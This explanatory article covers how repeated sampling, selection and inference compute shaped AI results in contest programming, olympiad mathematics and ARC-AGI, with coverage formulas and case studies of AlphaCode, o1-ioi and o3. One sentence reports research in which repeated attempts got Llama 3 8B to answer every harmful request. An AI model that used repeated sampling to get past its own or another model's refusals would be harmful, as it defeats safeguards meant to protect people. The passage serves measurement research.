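# How much inference compute, repeated sampling and selection lie behind AI results that beat human experts

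## How repeated attempts and selection raise a score

Inference compute is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computation used to train it. In ordinary use the amount is small, and the model writes one answer to each question. Many of the best-known AI results from 2022 to 2026 used much more. AI systems matched or beat human experts in programming contests, in olympiad mathematics, on ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles that people find fairly easy and on which AI systems long did badly) and, more recently, on open problems in research mathematics. They did so after reasoning for hours about a single problem, or after making hundreds or thousands of attempts, with some procedure to select the final answer.

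A score reached through repeated attempts and selection is hard to interpret. The same score can come from a model that has become better at solving problems, or from a fairly ordinary one that runs very fast, makes many attempts and has a good check to pick out a right answer. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how many attempts were made, how the winner was chosen and how much the whole process cost.

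### Thinking longer and trying more often

A language model writes its output one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes computation. Using more computation on an answer therefore mostly means writing more tokens, through either serial reasoning or parallel sampling. In serial reasoning, the model works longer on one line of thought, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and correcting mistakes, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. In parallel sampling, the model starts afresh on the same problem many times, and the runs differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. A complete run, which ends in one candidate answer, is an attempt, also called a sample in the technical literature.

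Given enough hardware, a thousand parallel attempts take hardly longer than one, whereas each step of serial reasoning has to wait for the step before it. Parallel attempts can also give better results. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using up to eight attempts at a problem. Several models either answered repeatedly with their earlier answers in view, or gave the same number of independent answers, from which a vote or a set of tests picked one. The independent answers did better on both the 2025 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and a collection of programming tasks, although a model that can see its earlier answers might be expected to learn from them.

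Accuracy stayed between 61% and 63% when Gu and colleagues put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of the question, so the longer prompt was not the cause. When the prompt included earlier answers, the models wrote much shorter reasoning and tended to copy those answers. On a problem whose answer is 735, the open model Qwen3-14B answered 147 in two consecutive rounds, in nearly the same words. The chain of answers caught up only when the researchers fed back the errors from every hidden test, and then only for two of the three models they tried. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may well revise better, but the experiment suggests that revision helps mainly when feedback from outside the model identifies the mistake.

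### What many attempts buy

Coverage, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which one. For k = 1 it is simply the single-attempt success rate, pass@1; call it p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, and what remains is the chance of at least one success:

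pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a problem that a model gets right once in 500 attempts, so that p = 0.2%. Any one attempt is close to hopeless. But 0.998 to the power of 1,024 is about 0.13, so 1,024 attempts contain at least one right answer with a probability of about 87%. (That number of attempts is a real one: it is what OpenAI's o3 model used per task in its costliest ARC-AGI run of December 2024.)

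| Single-attempt success rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice, researchers don't know p, so they estimate coverage from a limited number of attempts. They usually generate N attempts, count the C correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one correct attempt. With ten attempts, two of them correct, there are 120 possible groups of three, and 64 of them contain a correct attempt, which gives a pass@3 of 53%. Using 2/10 as p in the simple formula gives 49%, and this method underestimates coverage on average.

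*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used this estimate to measure how much coverage rises as the number of attempts increases to 10,000. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system scored 43%. The only exception was the Pythia family on the contest problems, where every model scored zero even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

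The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that on a given problem one failure does not make the next more likely. This fairly describes fresh runs of the same model. The assumption fails when one attempt can draw on another, as in the chains that Gu and colleagues studied, where eight answers may carry little more information than one or two.

It also breaks down, less obviously, when p is an average over many problems. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 1% on a hundred problems. If the rate is 1% on every problem, a hundred attempts at each will solve 63 of them and a thousand attempts will solve practically all. If instead the rate is 9.1% on ten problems and 0.1% on the other ninety, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts at each solve only about 19 problems and a thousand about 67. The model solves the ten easier problems early, and after that more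 attempts help only with the ninety hard ones.

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of average coverage, which is close to the share of failures once failures are few, falls roughly as a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and the constants a and b depend on the model and the problem set. On any single problem, however, the formula predicts a much faster, exponential fall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this exponential fall on every individual problem and showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems with different success rates p. It appears with exponent b exactly when the density of these success rates is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and doubling the attempts halves the failures. With b = 0.3,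 halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

One exception in the data came from tests of how many attempts it takes to get a model to answer a harmful request. Llama 3 8B answered every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and the success curve rose faster than any power law. A benchmark score that rises slowly with each tenfold increase in attempts therefore reflects how difficulty is distributed across the problems, and gives little idea of the chance of solving any particular one.

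### Picking the right answer

Coverage alone does not help a person who needs the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random a thousand times per problem would reach 63% coverage without being able to do any mathematics. Turning coverage into a score requires selection, which is any procedure that picks one or a few answers from many attempts.

The MATH results of Brown and colleagues show how often selection can miss correct answers. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The accuracy of the best selection method they tried rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Most of the correct answers appear not to have been lucky guesses. The team read 105 of the same model's solutions to easier word problems that ended in the right number,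 and the reasoning was sound in over 90% of them.

Majority voting, the simplest method, picks the final answer that occurs most often. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer reaches 10%, a large enough vote is almost always right, even though a single attempt is usually wrong. But if 30% are right and 45% give the same wrong answer, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win, so accuracy on that problem falls from 30% with one attempt towards zero with many. Over a whole problem set, accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one. The curves of Brown and colleagues went flat at around 100 attempts because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but never wins a vote.

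Voting also requires answers that can be compared for equality, which rules out proofs and most programs. For programs, a substitute called clustering runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups those that produce the same outputs, and submits one from the largest group. This is a vote on behaviour and can go wrong in the same way, but a contest that allows several submissions reduces the problem because entrants can submit a program from each of the largest groups.

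Another advantage of programs is that they can be tested. A contest problem usually comes with a few example inputs and outputs, and any candidate that fails them can be discarded. If there are too few examples, a model can write more tests. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write twelve more per problem and kept the program that passed the most. But tests can pass incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave different verdicts on the same program from one run to the next, and that the tests for 35 of 122 contest problems rejected solutions known to be correct. Their 56% on SWE-bench Lite also counts a bug as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own grading tests, which a programmer with a new bug would not have.

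When candidates can't be checked by running them, a judge model can read them instead, and it may be the same model that wrote them. *OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a judge on 500 pairs of programs. Scoring each program by itself was 59% accurate, while asking which of two was more likely to be correct was 86% accurate. A judge that sees one solution at a time passes most of the right ones but also many of the wrong ones, whereas comparing two solutions doesn't require a fixed standard of what is good enough.

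Zhou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, to pick a single winner from the pairwise comparisons. Each candidate i has a strength s_i, and the probability that i beats j is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))). They fit the strengths to the observed results, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. They tried this on 192 hard programming problems with 20 attempts each from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A single attempt was right 61% of the time, the pairwise choice was right on 72% of the problems, and at least one of the 20 attempts was right on 83%. Selection therefore closed about half of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice among the 20. It closed less of the gap on the hardest third of the problems, where the corresponding figures were 11%, 23% and 50%.

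A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons than comparing every pair of candidates. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, paired off eight candidates and had five judges decide each match, each judging one aspect, such as logical soundness. Judge models tend to favour a candidate because of its position in the prompt, so each judge saw each pair in both orders, and a coin toss settled contradictory verdicts. With GPT-5.2 on 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, majority voting got 27% right, a reward model trained to score answers got 30%, counting separate approvals from the same five judges got 37%, and the tournament got 40%.

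When a right answer met a wrong one, the judges in these tournaments chose the right one between 78% and 92% of the time. A lone right answer has to win three matches in a row, which it would do between 48% and 79% of the time if the judges' errors were independent. They may not be, since a judge that misreads a solution once will probably misread it again. Guan and Du also tried asking the same judge one general question five times per match, and this raised the score only from 28% to 31%. Selection can even lower accuracy when judges have little basis for choosing. On 82 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test drawn from many academic subjects, Zhou and colleagues' method lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 54.3%. The losses were in the humanities and other subjects without clear-cut answers, though the samples there were very small.

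The strictest selector is a formal proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of a proof written in a language such as Lean or Isabelle follows from the ones before. Wrong proofs then only use up computing time, and any rise in coverage raises the score. In July 2026, for example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. The counterexample was found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable, and formal checks appeared the same day. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gave an independent check in Isabelle. People still have to check whether the formal statement matches the original question.

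### When the check makes mistakes

Most problems have no proof checker, and a verifier (whatever checks a candidate answer) will accept some wrong answers. Even with a good verifier, most of the accepted answers can be wrong. Suppose p = 1%, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The verifier accepts 9 of the right ones and about 50 of the wrong ones, so only about 15% of the accepted answers are right.

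More attempts do not raise the share of accepted answers that are right. Making 100,000 attempts instead of 1,000 produces a hundred times as many accepted answers, but still only 15% of them are right. A second check with the same error rates would lift the share to 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, which is unlikely if both checks come from similar models. A better solver helps much more. If p, the chance that an attempt is right, is 50%, then 95% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right.

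Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model cannot always match a strong one through repeated sampling. If a model keeps making attempts until a verifier accepts one, its accuracy on a problem cannot exceed the share of accepted answers that are right, however large the budget. If a stronger model's single attempts are right more often than that, more sampling will not let the weaker model catch up.

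They tested the argument on two sets of simple programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests, which were limited, served as the verifier, and a much larger set determined which programs were counted as correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. One such program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Several of the models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however large their budget. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted, even if computation was free. This is again because the tasks vary in difficulty. Models usually produce a program that passes the tests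 for an easy task within a few attempts, so later attempts go to the hard tasks, where the success rate is low and more wrong programs are accepted.

This result may not generalize, because the experiments used models from 2024 and elementary tasks with poor tests. For some model families, false acceptances rose only slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile. As Stroebl and colleagues point out, the ceiling disappears with a proof checker. Still, their result is a reason for caution about some of the more hopeful findings. Brown and colleagues had reported that five attempts per problem by the cheap DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs for $10.80 in total, compared with 24% for single attempts by GPT-4o at $39 and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $51. In that comparison, the same tests were used to select the winning program and to grade it, so any wrong program that passed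 them counted as a success.

### Amplification or quality

A coverage of 87% can come from 1,024 attempts with a 0.2% chance of success each, four attempts at 40%, or one at 87%. This is the root of a disagreement about what the headline results mean.

According to the amplification view, AI results that beat human experts come mainly from fast, ordinary competence multiplied by search and selection. Benn Stancil's essay *Brute intelligence* (July 2026) gives a strong version of this view. Stancil pictures a million scientists in a million laboratories all attempting the same thing, and writes that the AI behind the summer's mathematical discoveries is "not necessarily smarter than today's mathematicians, but it's faster". The essay also quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who says that people miss a short counterexample because "it's a pain to search through all this stuff", and that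 AI will find it. In December 2025, the Fields medallist Terence Tao had proposed the term "artificial general cleverness". The Decoder's *Terence Tao proposes "artificial general cleverness" as a more honest label* reports that Tao meant the ability to solve complex problems by partly improvised methods. These methods may be random or rely on raw computing power, and they work best where strict tests filter out the failures.

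The experiments give this view some support. Zhou and colleagues then had the model rewrite its candidates in response to the judges' criticism, for three rounds. The final choices were right on 83% of the problems, the same share that at least one of the first 20 attempts had already solved. In runs with two weaker models, seventeen problems that no initial attempt had solved stayed below a 5% success rate in every later round. Zhou and colleagues say the method "amplifies partial competence", but add that they did not test this directly.

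According to the quality view, the headline results come mainly from better single attempts. Its best argument is that search only works when the solver is already close. Suppose a solution takes twenty correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each decision right half the time completes the chain about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each right nine times in ten completes it about once in eight. No plausible budget makes up for that difference, and harder problems have longer chains. The Pythia models' 10,000 failures per problem support this argument, as does the ceiling described by Stroebl and colleagues. Tao also wrote that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force", a remark quoted in Stancil's essay. Stancil replies that testing educated guesses is different from testing every possibility. But that reply concedes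 a good deal to the quality view, because it leaves unexplained how the model makes educated guesses. Whether training supplies that ability, or only makes the model's existing good guesses more frequent, is a separate dispute.

The two views line up fairly well with distinctions that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the three forms he described. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster; a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together; and a quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. On the amplification view, AI has speed and a rather primitive kind of collective intelligence, while on the quality view it has at least the beginnings of the third form. The collective is primitive because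 collectives do best on tasks that can be divided into parts, and independent attempts each repeat the whole job. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, a person running ten times faster finishes in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side are only a little quicker than one. Bostrom also held that each form could eventually produce the others, so the distinction concerns how a system gets its results more than which results it can eventually achieve.

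Both views depend on whether single attempts have improved, but what counts as a single attempt varies. A reasoning model may try and abandon several approaches before it commits to an answer, and all of that counts as one attempt. Gu and colleagues note that systems such as the Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 also run several lines of thought in parallel within one answer. For Brown and colleagues, one attempt at a GitHub bug was a whole series of exchanges between the model and its editing tools. A rise in pass@1 may therefore mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or that more of the trial and error now happens within each attempt. The system of Zhou and colleagues submits one program per problem and is right 83% of the time, but it makes about 285 calls to a model whose own first attempts are right 61% of the time.

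## Programming contests entered with thousands of samples, 2022 to 2024

Contest programming was the first field in which AI systems matched human competitors by mass sampling. DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, OpenAI published its results for o3 three years later, and by September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) had reported a gold-medal-level result at the world finals of the main university contest. The older results remain useful because the developers published sample counts, selection methods and scores for several stages of their systems, so readers can estimate what each stage contributed.

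### The judge and the submission limit

In a typical contest, entrants have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem is several paragraphs long, with a few example inputs and outputs. Entrants send their programs to the judge, a server that runs each one on a large set of hidden tests. A program must give the right output on every test within the time and memory limits.

This judge is an unusually good verifier because it is automatic, leaves no room for opinion and uses carefully vetted tests. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark built from contest problems, describes how a coordinator and at least two expert testers usually attack the test data until no known faulty or slow program gets through. Tests from other sources are often much weaker. The AlphaCode team copied problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent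 contests, but the copied tests were incomplete because the site does not show its longest tests in full. The team read one accepted program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved. With the copied tests, 62% of those programs were wrong. Generating many more tests cut the figure to 4%, but another 42% were still too slow for the real judge.

With a judge this strict, an entrant with unlimited submissions would not need selection. It could submit every program it had, and its score would equal its coverage. Codeforces discourages this by deducting points for wrong submissions, and the IOI, the international informatics olympiad for school students, limited entrants to 50 submissions per task in 2024.

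Fifty submissions are plenty for a person who writes one program at a time, but a system with 10,000 candidate programs can submit only 0.5% of them. If a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, its 10,000 candidates will almost certainly include a correct one, but 50 picked at random will include one only about 5% of the time. A submission limit therefore tests how well the entrant can identify its correct programs before submitting them.

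### AlphaCode

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built around this constraint. DeepMind announced the system in February 2022 in *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, and the paper appeared in *Science* that December. The team trained the largest model, which had 41 billion parameters, first on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on human solutions to about 13,000 contest problems.

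For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To avoid near-copies, the team added a random difficulty rating and random topic tags to the prompt for each sample. The tags changed which algorithms the model tried. On one problem about the remainders of a prime number, the model wrote 29 correct programs with the tag "number theory" and nine with the tag "brute force", from the same number of samples. Nobody knows the right tag during a contest, but varying the tags from sample to sample worked better than using one random set per problem.

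Filtering on the example tests then removed about 99% of these programs. It left no programs for roughly one problem in ten, but tens of thousands for many others.

The system ran up to 8,192 of the survivors on 50 new test inputs, which a separate model had written, and clustered them by behaviour. It then submitted up to ten programs, one from each cluster, starting with the largest cluster. Li and colleagues suggest that this order worked best because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

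DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, submitting its programs after the contests had ended. AlphaCode's average position was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median. DeepMind estimated its rating, on a scale similar to the Elo ratings used in chess, at 1238, higher than 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. For these results, DeepMind simulated running 7,500 of Google's TPU chips throughout each contest, or 15,000 chip-hours for a two-hour contest.

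The team chose the limit of ten; Codeforces would have accepted more submissions. Without the limit, AlphaCode's average position improved only to the top 48.8%, while its average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. The hardest problem it solved, rated 1800 for difficulty, took 91 wrong submissions first. One of the easiest, rated 900, took 359 in one run. In those cases, the judge selected the correct program. Penalties for wrong submissions cancelled much of the gain in ranking.

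Li and colleagues measured the effect of sampling on a separate set of 117 problems, with ten submissions per problem. With clustering, the largest model solved 21.0% of them with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. Each tenfold increase in samples added between two and six percentage points. When the ten submissions were picked at random without filtering, extra samples brought no improvement.

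On the same problems, only 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed the example tests, so its single-attempt success rate must have been lower. Nearly all of AlphaCode's score came from sampling and filtering, which makes it one of the clearest cases on record for the amplification view.

Even so, the search depended heavily on what the model had learned. When the researchers reworded a problem to ask for the opposite, the share of programs that solved the original problem fell from 17% to 0.1%, so the model was not just trying every program of a familiar type. A small model trained on GitHub code solved 12.4% of problems using 1,000 samples each, while a model of the same size without that training solved only 10.5% using 100,000. Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase in samples, and Li and colleagues concluded that improving the model was an effective way to avoid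 the exponential growth in samples that search would otherwise need.

### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes much the same pipeline as the first AlphaCode, with a better model. The team fine-tuned several versions of Gemini Pro, which was then a new general-purpose model, and used them to generate up to a million C++ programs per problem in total. The example tests removed about 95% of the programs, leaving 50,000 on average. The team then grouped these by clustering and kept the ten largest groups. Another Gemini model, trained to estimate whether a program was correct, chose the best candidate in each group, a step that the first AlphaCode did not have.

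AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests within ten submissions, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 performed better than 85% of entrants, up from about 46% for AlphaCode. Sample efficiency improved much more, since AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million.

Better selection can explain little of that gain. If 5% of 100 programs pass the example tests, about five are left, and a system with ten submissions can submit them all. Clustering and the scoring model therefore make almost no difference at that budget, except on easy problems where many more programs pass. The improvement must come mostly from better programs, which supports the quality view, although the system still relied on mass sampling for its best score.

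The factor of 10,000 applies to samples, not computation, because Google DeepMind did not publish the size of Gemini Pro or the cost of a sample. It also did not explain in the report how it had kept the contest problems and their published solutions out of Gemini's training data. It called the system "too costly to operate at scale".

### OpenAI at the 2024 informatics olympiad

The informatics olympiad (IOI) sets six problems over two days, with ten hours in total. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that usually pose the problem under easier or harder conditions. Under the 2026 IOI rules, the final score for a subtask is the best score from any submission, so a contestant can collect points for one problem with several different programs. The judge reports the score for each subtask after every submission, so entrants can learn from failed attempts.

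OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 olympiad and first described the result in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It built the system on o1, its first reasoning model, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. o1 could also run and correct its own code within one attempt. For o1-ioi, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a selection procedure, which *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes.

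The procedure was more elaborate than AlphaCode's. OpenAI split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 per problem, which would be several times fewer.) The model then wrote programs to generate 256 random test inputs for each subtask, and other programs to check that these inputs obeyed the problem's rules. OpenAI kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it, then clustered the candidate programs by their outputs on the remaining inputs.

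OpenAI scored each program on its results on the public tests, its errors on the generated tests and a learned estimate of its quality. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it, so that one large cluster of wrong programs could not use up all the allowed submissions. OpenAI set the weights by simulating the submission process on problems from earlier olympiads.

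The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, rotating through the subtasks from hardest to easiest. Once it had solved a subtask that was included in a harder one, it discarded any candidate for the harder subtask whose output differed from the accepted program's on the easier inputs. A few verdicts from the judge could therefore eliminate many programs.

OpenAI later ran a version of o3, the successor to o1, on the same six problems. The scores below are out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360.

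| System | Submissions per problem | How the submissions were chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi | 50 | hand-built selection | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | no selection | 362.14 |
| o3 | 50 | the 50 attempts that used the most computation, out of 1,024 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi officially scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model would have scored 362, enough for a gold medal. It had already written programs good enough to earn the extra 149 points, but the selection procedure did not find them in time. Choosing programs at random would have scored 156, so the selection procedure gained 57 of the 206 points available above that score, a little over a quarter.

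No contestant could have made 10,000 submissions for a single problem, because that would take almost seven days at one submission per task per minute, the normal maximum under the 2026 rules. An OpenAI researcher who posts on Codeforces as yummy published the programs behind the higher score of 362.14, described them as the best among 10,000 submissions, and added that there was "still a ways to go until top human performance". That is a fair reading, because the score measures coverage, with the olympiad's own judge used to select the best submissions.

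Selection worked better in simulated Codeforces contests, where OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem. Without any special strategy, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it by 285 points to 2092, and the full procedure, which added clustering and scoring, raised it by another 122 to 2214.

### What o3 still needed

With o3, OpenAI dropped the subtask prompts, the clusters and the tuned penalties. It gave the model the whole problem, drew 1,024 attempts, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, in effect those with the longest reasoning. This was enough for a gold-medal score under the normal submission limit. OpenAI ran the test after the olympiad, with a model whose training data ended before the event.

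Reinforcement learning trained o3 to do part of the selection that had been hand-built for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but obviously correct, ran both on small random inputs and compared the results. The hand-built procedure for o1-ioi had also generated inputs and compared programs, but o3 did this within an attempt and could correct mistakes before finishing it.

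However, better checking of finished programs cannot explain the whole improvement. Even a perfect choice among 10,000 of o1-ioi's programs per problem gave only 362.14 points, and o3 scored more with 50 submissions from a pool about a tenth of the size. o3 must have written programs that o1-ioi rarely or never produced. The comparison cannot show how much of this came from better ideas and how much from testing and repair within the attempt, because both changed at once.

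o3's olympiad result still involved search. OpenAI emphasised that the model did not depend on programming strategies designed by people, but it sampled 1,024 attempts per problem and selected the longest ones. The company did not publish an olympiad score for a single o3 attempt, or for 50 attempts chosen at random, so it is unclear how much o3 needed the search. OpenAI published more detailed figures for Codeforces, where an early version of o3 reached a rating of 2724, above 99.8% of competitors.

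For those contests OpenAI drew 1,162 attempts per problem, used a learned scoring function to rank them, and allowed ten submissions. An appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* lists how many attempts were correct on each problem. Adding up the figures for all 102 problems gives the following picture:

| What counts as solving a problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
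| One attempt (average) | 46 |
| Ten attempts chosen at random (average) | 62 |
| Ten attempts chosen by the learned ranking | 73 |
| At least one correct attempt among all 1,162 | 79 |

A single attempt by the first AlphaCode was correct less than 1% of the time, while one by o3 was correct 45% of the time on problems covering the same range of difficulty ratings. But making more attempts and choosing among them accounted for 27 of the 73 solved problems behind o3's rating of 2724. These were mostly harder problems, which also carry more points. On 11 of the solved problems, fewer than one attempt in twenty was correct. For one of these, nine of the 1,162 programs were correct, so ten random submissions would have succeeded 8% of the time. With the ranking, o3 solved it on the fourth submission.

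Ratings like these therefore depend a good deal on the number of attempts allowed. Zheng and colleagues measured this independently with o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. At its medium setting, it was rated 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. Under the Elo formula, a player with the higher rating would finish ahead of one with the lower in about 96% of contests. *Humanity's Last Code Exam*, another 2025 benchmark, reports a similar gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini achieved medal-level scores on past contests, although their single-attempt success rates were fairly low.

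Game theory and greedy algorithms were among the kinds of problem on which o4-mini gained most from ten attempts. On these problems, a contestant can often guess the right rule without proving it, and the judge accepts a correct guess whether or not the model could have justified it. But every version of o4-mini that Zheng and colleagues tested scored zero on the hardest problems, rated above 3000, even with additional attempts.

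## o3 on ARC-AGI and the price of a thousand samples per task, December 2024

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, along with a result on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had tested an early version of the model, now called o3-preview, twice on 100 puzzles, with six samples per puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. Few published results isolate the effect of sampling so well, because the model and the puzzles were the same in both runs.

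### The puzzles and the two guesses

The AI researcher François Chollet published the benchmark in 2019, and its first version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a toy example from ARC Prize, each input is a two-by-two grid with one coloured cell, and each output is the same grid filled with that colour. Real tasks have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit representing a colour.

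Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows, so every task follows a different rule. Solvers need only the basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting that children typically acquire before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Of the 1,000 tasks, 800 are public, half for training and half for evaluation. Another 100 are fully private. The remaining 100 are "semi-private" because ARC Prize does not publish them but has to send them to companies' servers when it tests commercial models.

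The solver gets two guesses per test grid, and a guess counts only if every cell is right. A system that generates 1,024 answers for a grid can therefore submit only two of them, a much tighter limit than the ten or fifty submissions in programming contests. As in those contests, a solver that writes its candidate rules as programs can partly check them against the examples.

With that check, even crude search can score fairly well. Brute-force program search could have reached 49% as early as 2020, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's competition. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes how Ryan Greenblatt scored 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task and testing them on the examples. Language models that answered directly did much worse. GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private tasks, and o1-preview scored 18%. The best OpenAI model before o3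 was o1 pro, at about 50%, according to a list by ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop that appears in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

### What 170 times the computation bought

The scores and token totals below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The last column is the token total divided by the number of samples.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens for all tasks | Tokens per sample |
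|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 56,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 56,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | 46,000 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | 23,000 |

On the semi-private tasks, samples were the same average length in both runs, so all the extra computation went into generating more samples. (ARC Prize gives the increase as 172 times; the token counts imply 170.) Each task took 13.8 minutes in the larger run and 1.3 in the smaller, which means that many of the samples must have run in parallel. The public tasks are harder to compare because samples in the larger run were only half as long, and ARC Prize did not explain why.

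On the semi-private tasks, the 1,024-sample run scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the six-sample run, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase in samples. AlphaCode had gained two to six points for each tenfold increase. At the prices now on ARC Prize's page, the six-sample run cost $2,680, or about $35 for each task it solved. The 1,024-sample run cost $456,000, or roughly $38,000 for each additional task solved. With only 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of three to four points, but the gain is unlikely to be chance because both runs used the same tasks and the score on the 400 public tasks also rose, by 8.7 points.

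Six samples were therefore enough to reach most of the 87.5% score, which is evidence against attributing the result to a thousand tries per puzzle. Six samples still used about 335,000 tokens. ARC Prize did not publish a score for one sample, so the single-attempt success rate is unknown.

It is also unclear how o3-preview turned 1,024 samples into an answer. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* mentions that its testers had to set the number of samples separately from the reasoning effort, and describes voting or consensus as the way to combine parallel samples. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), understood that the samples were independent and that the most common answer was chosen. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, using a model to evaluate them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute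 for AI, whom Mitchell quotes, thought that o3 might be a single language model with no separate search.

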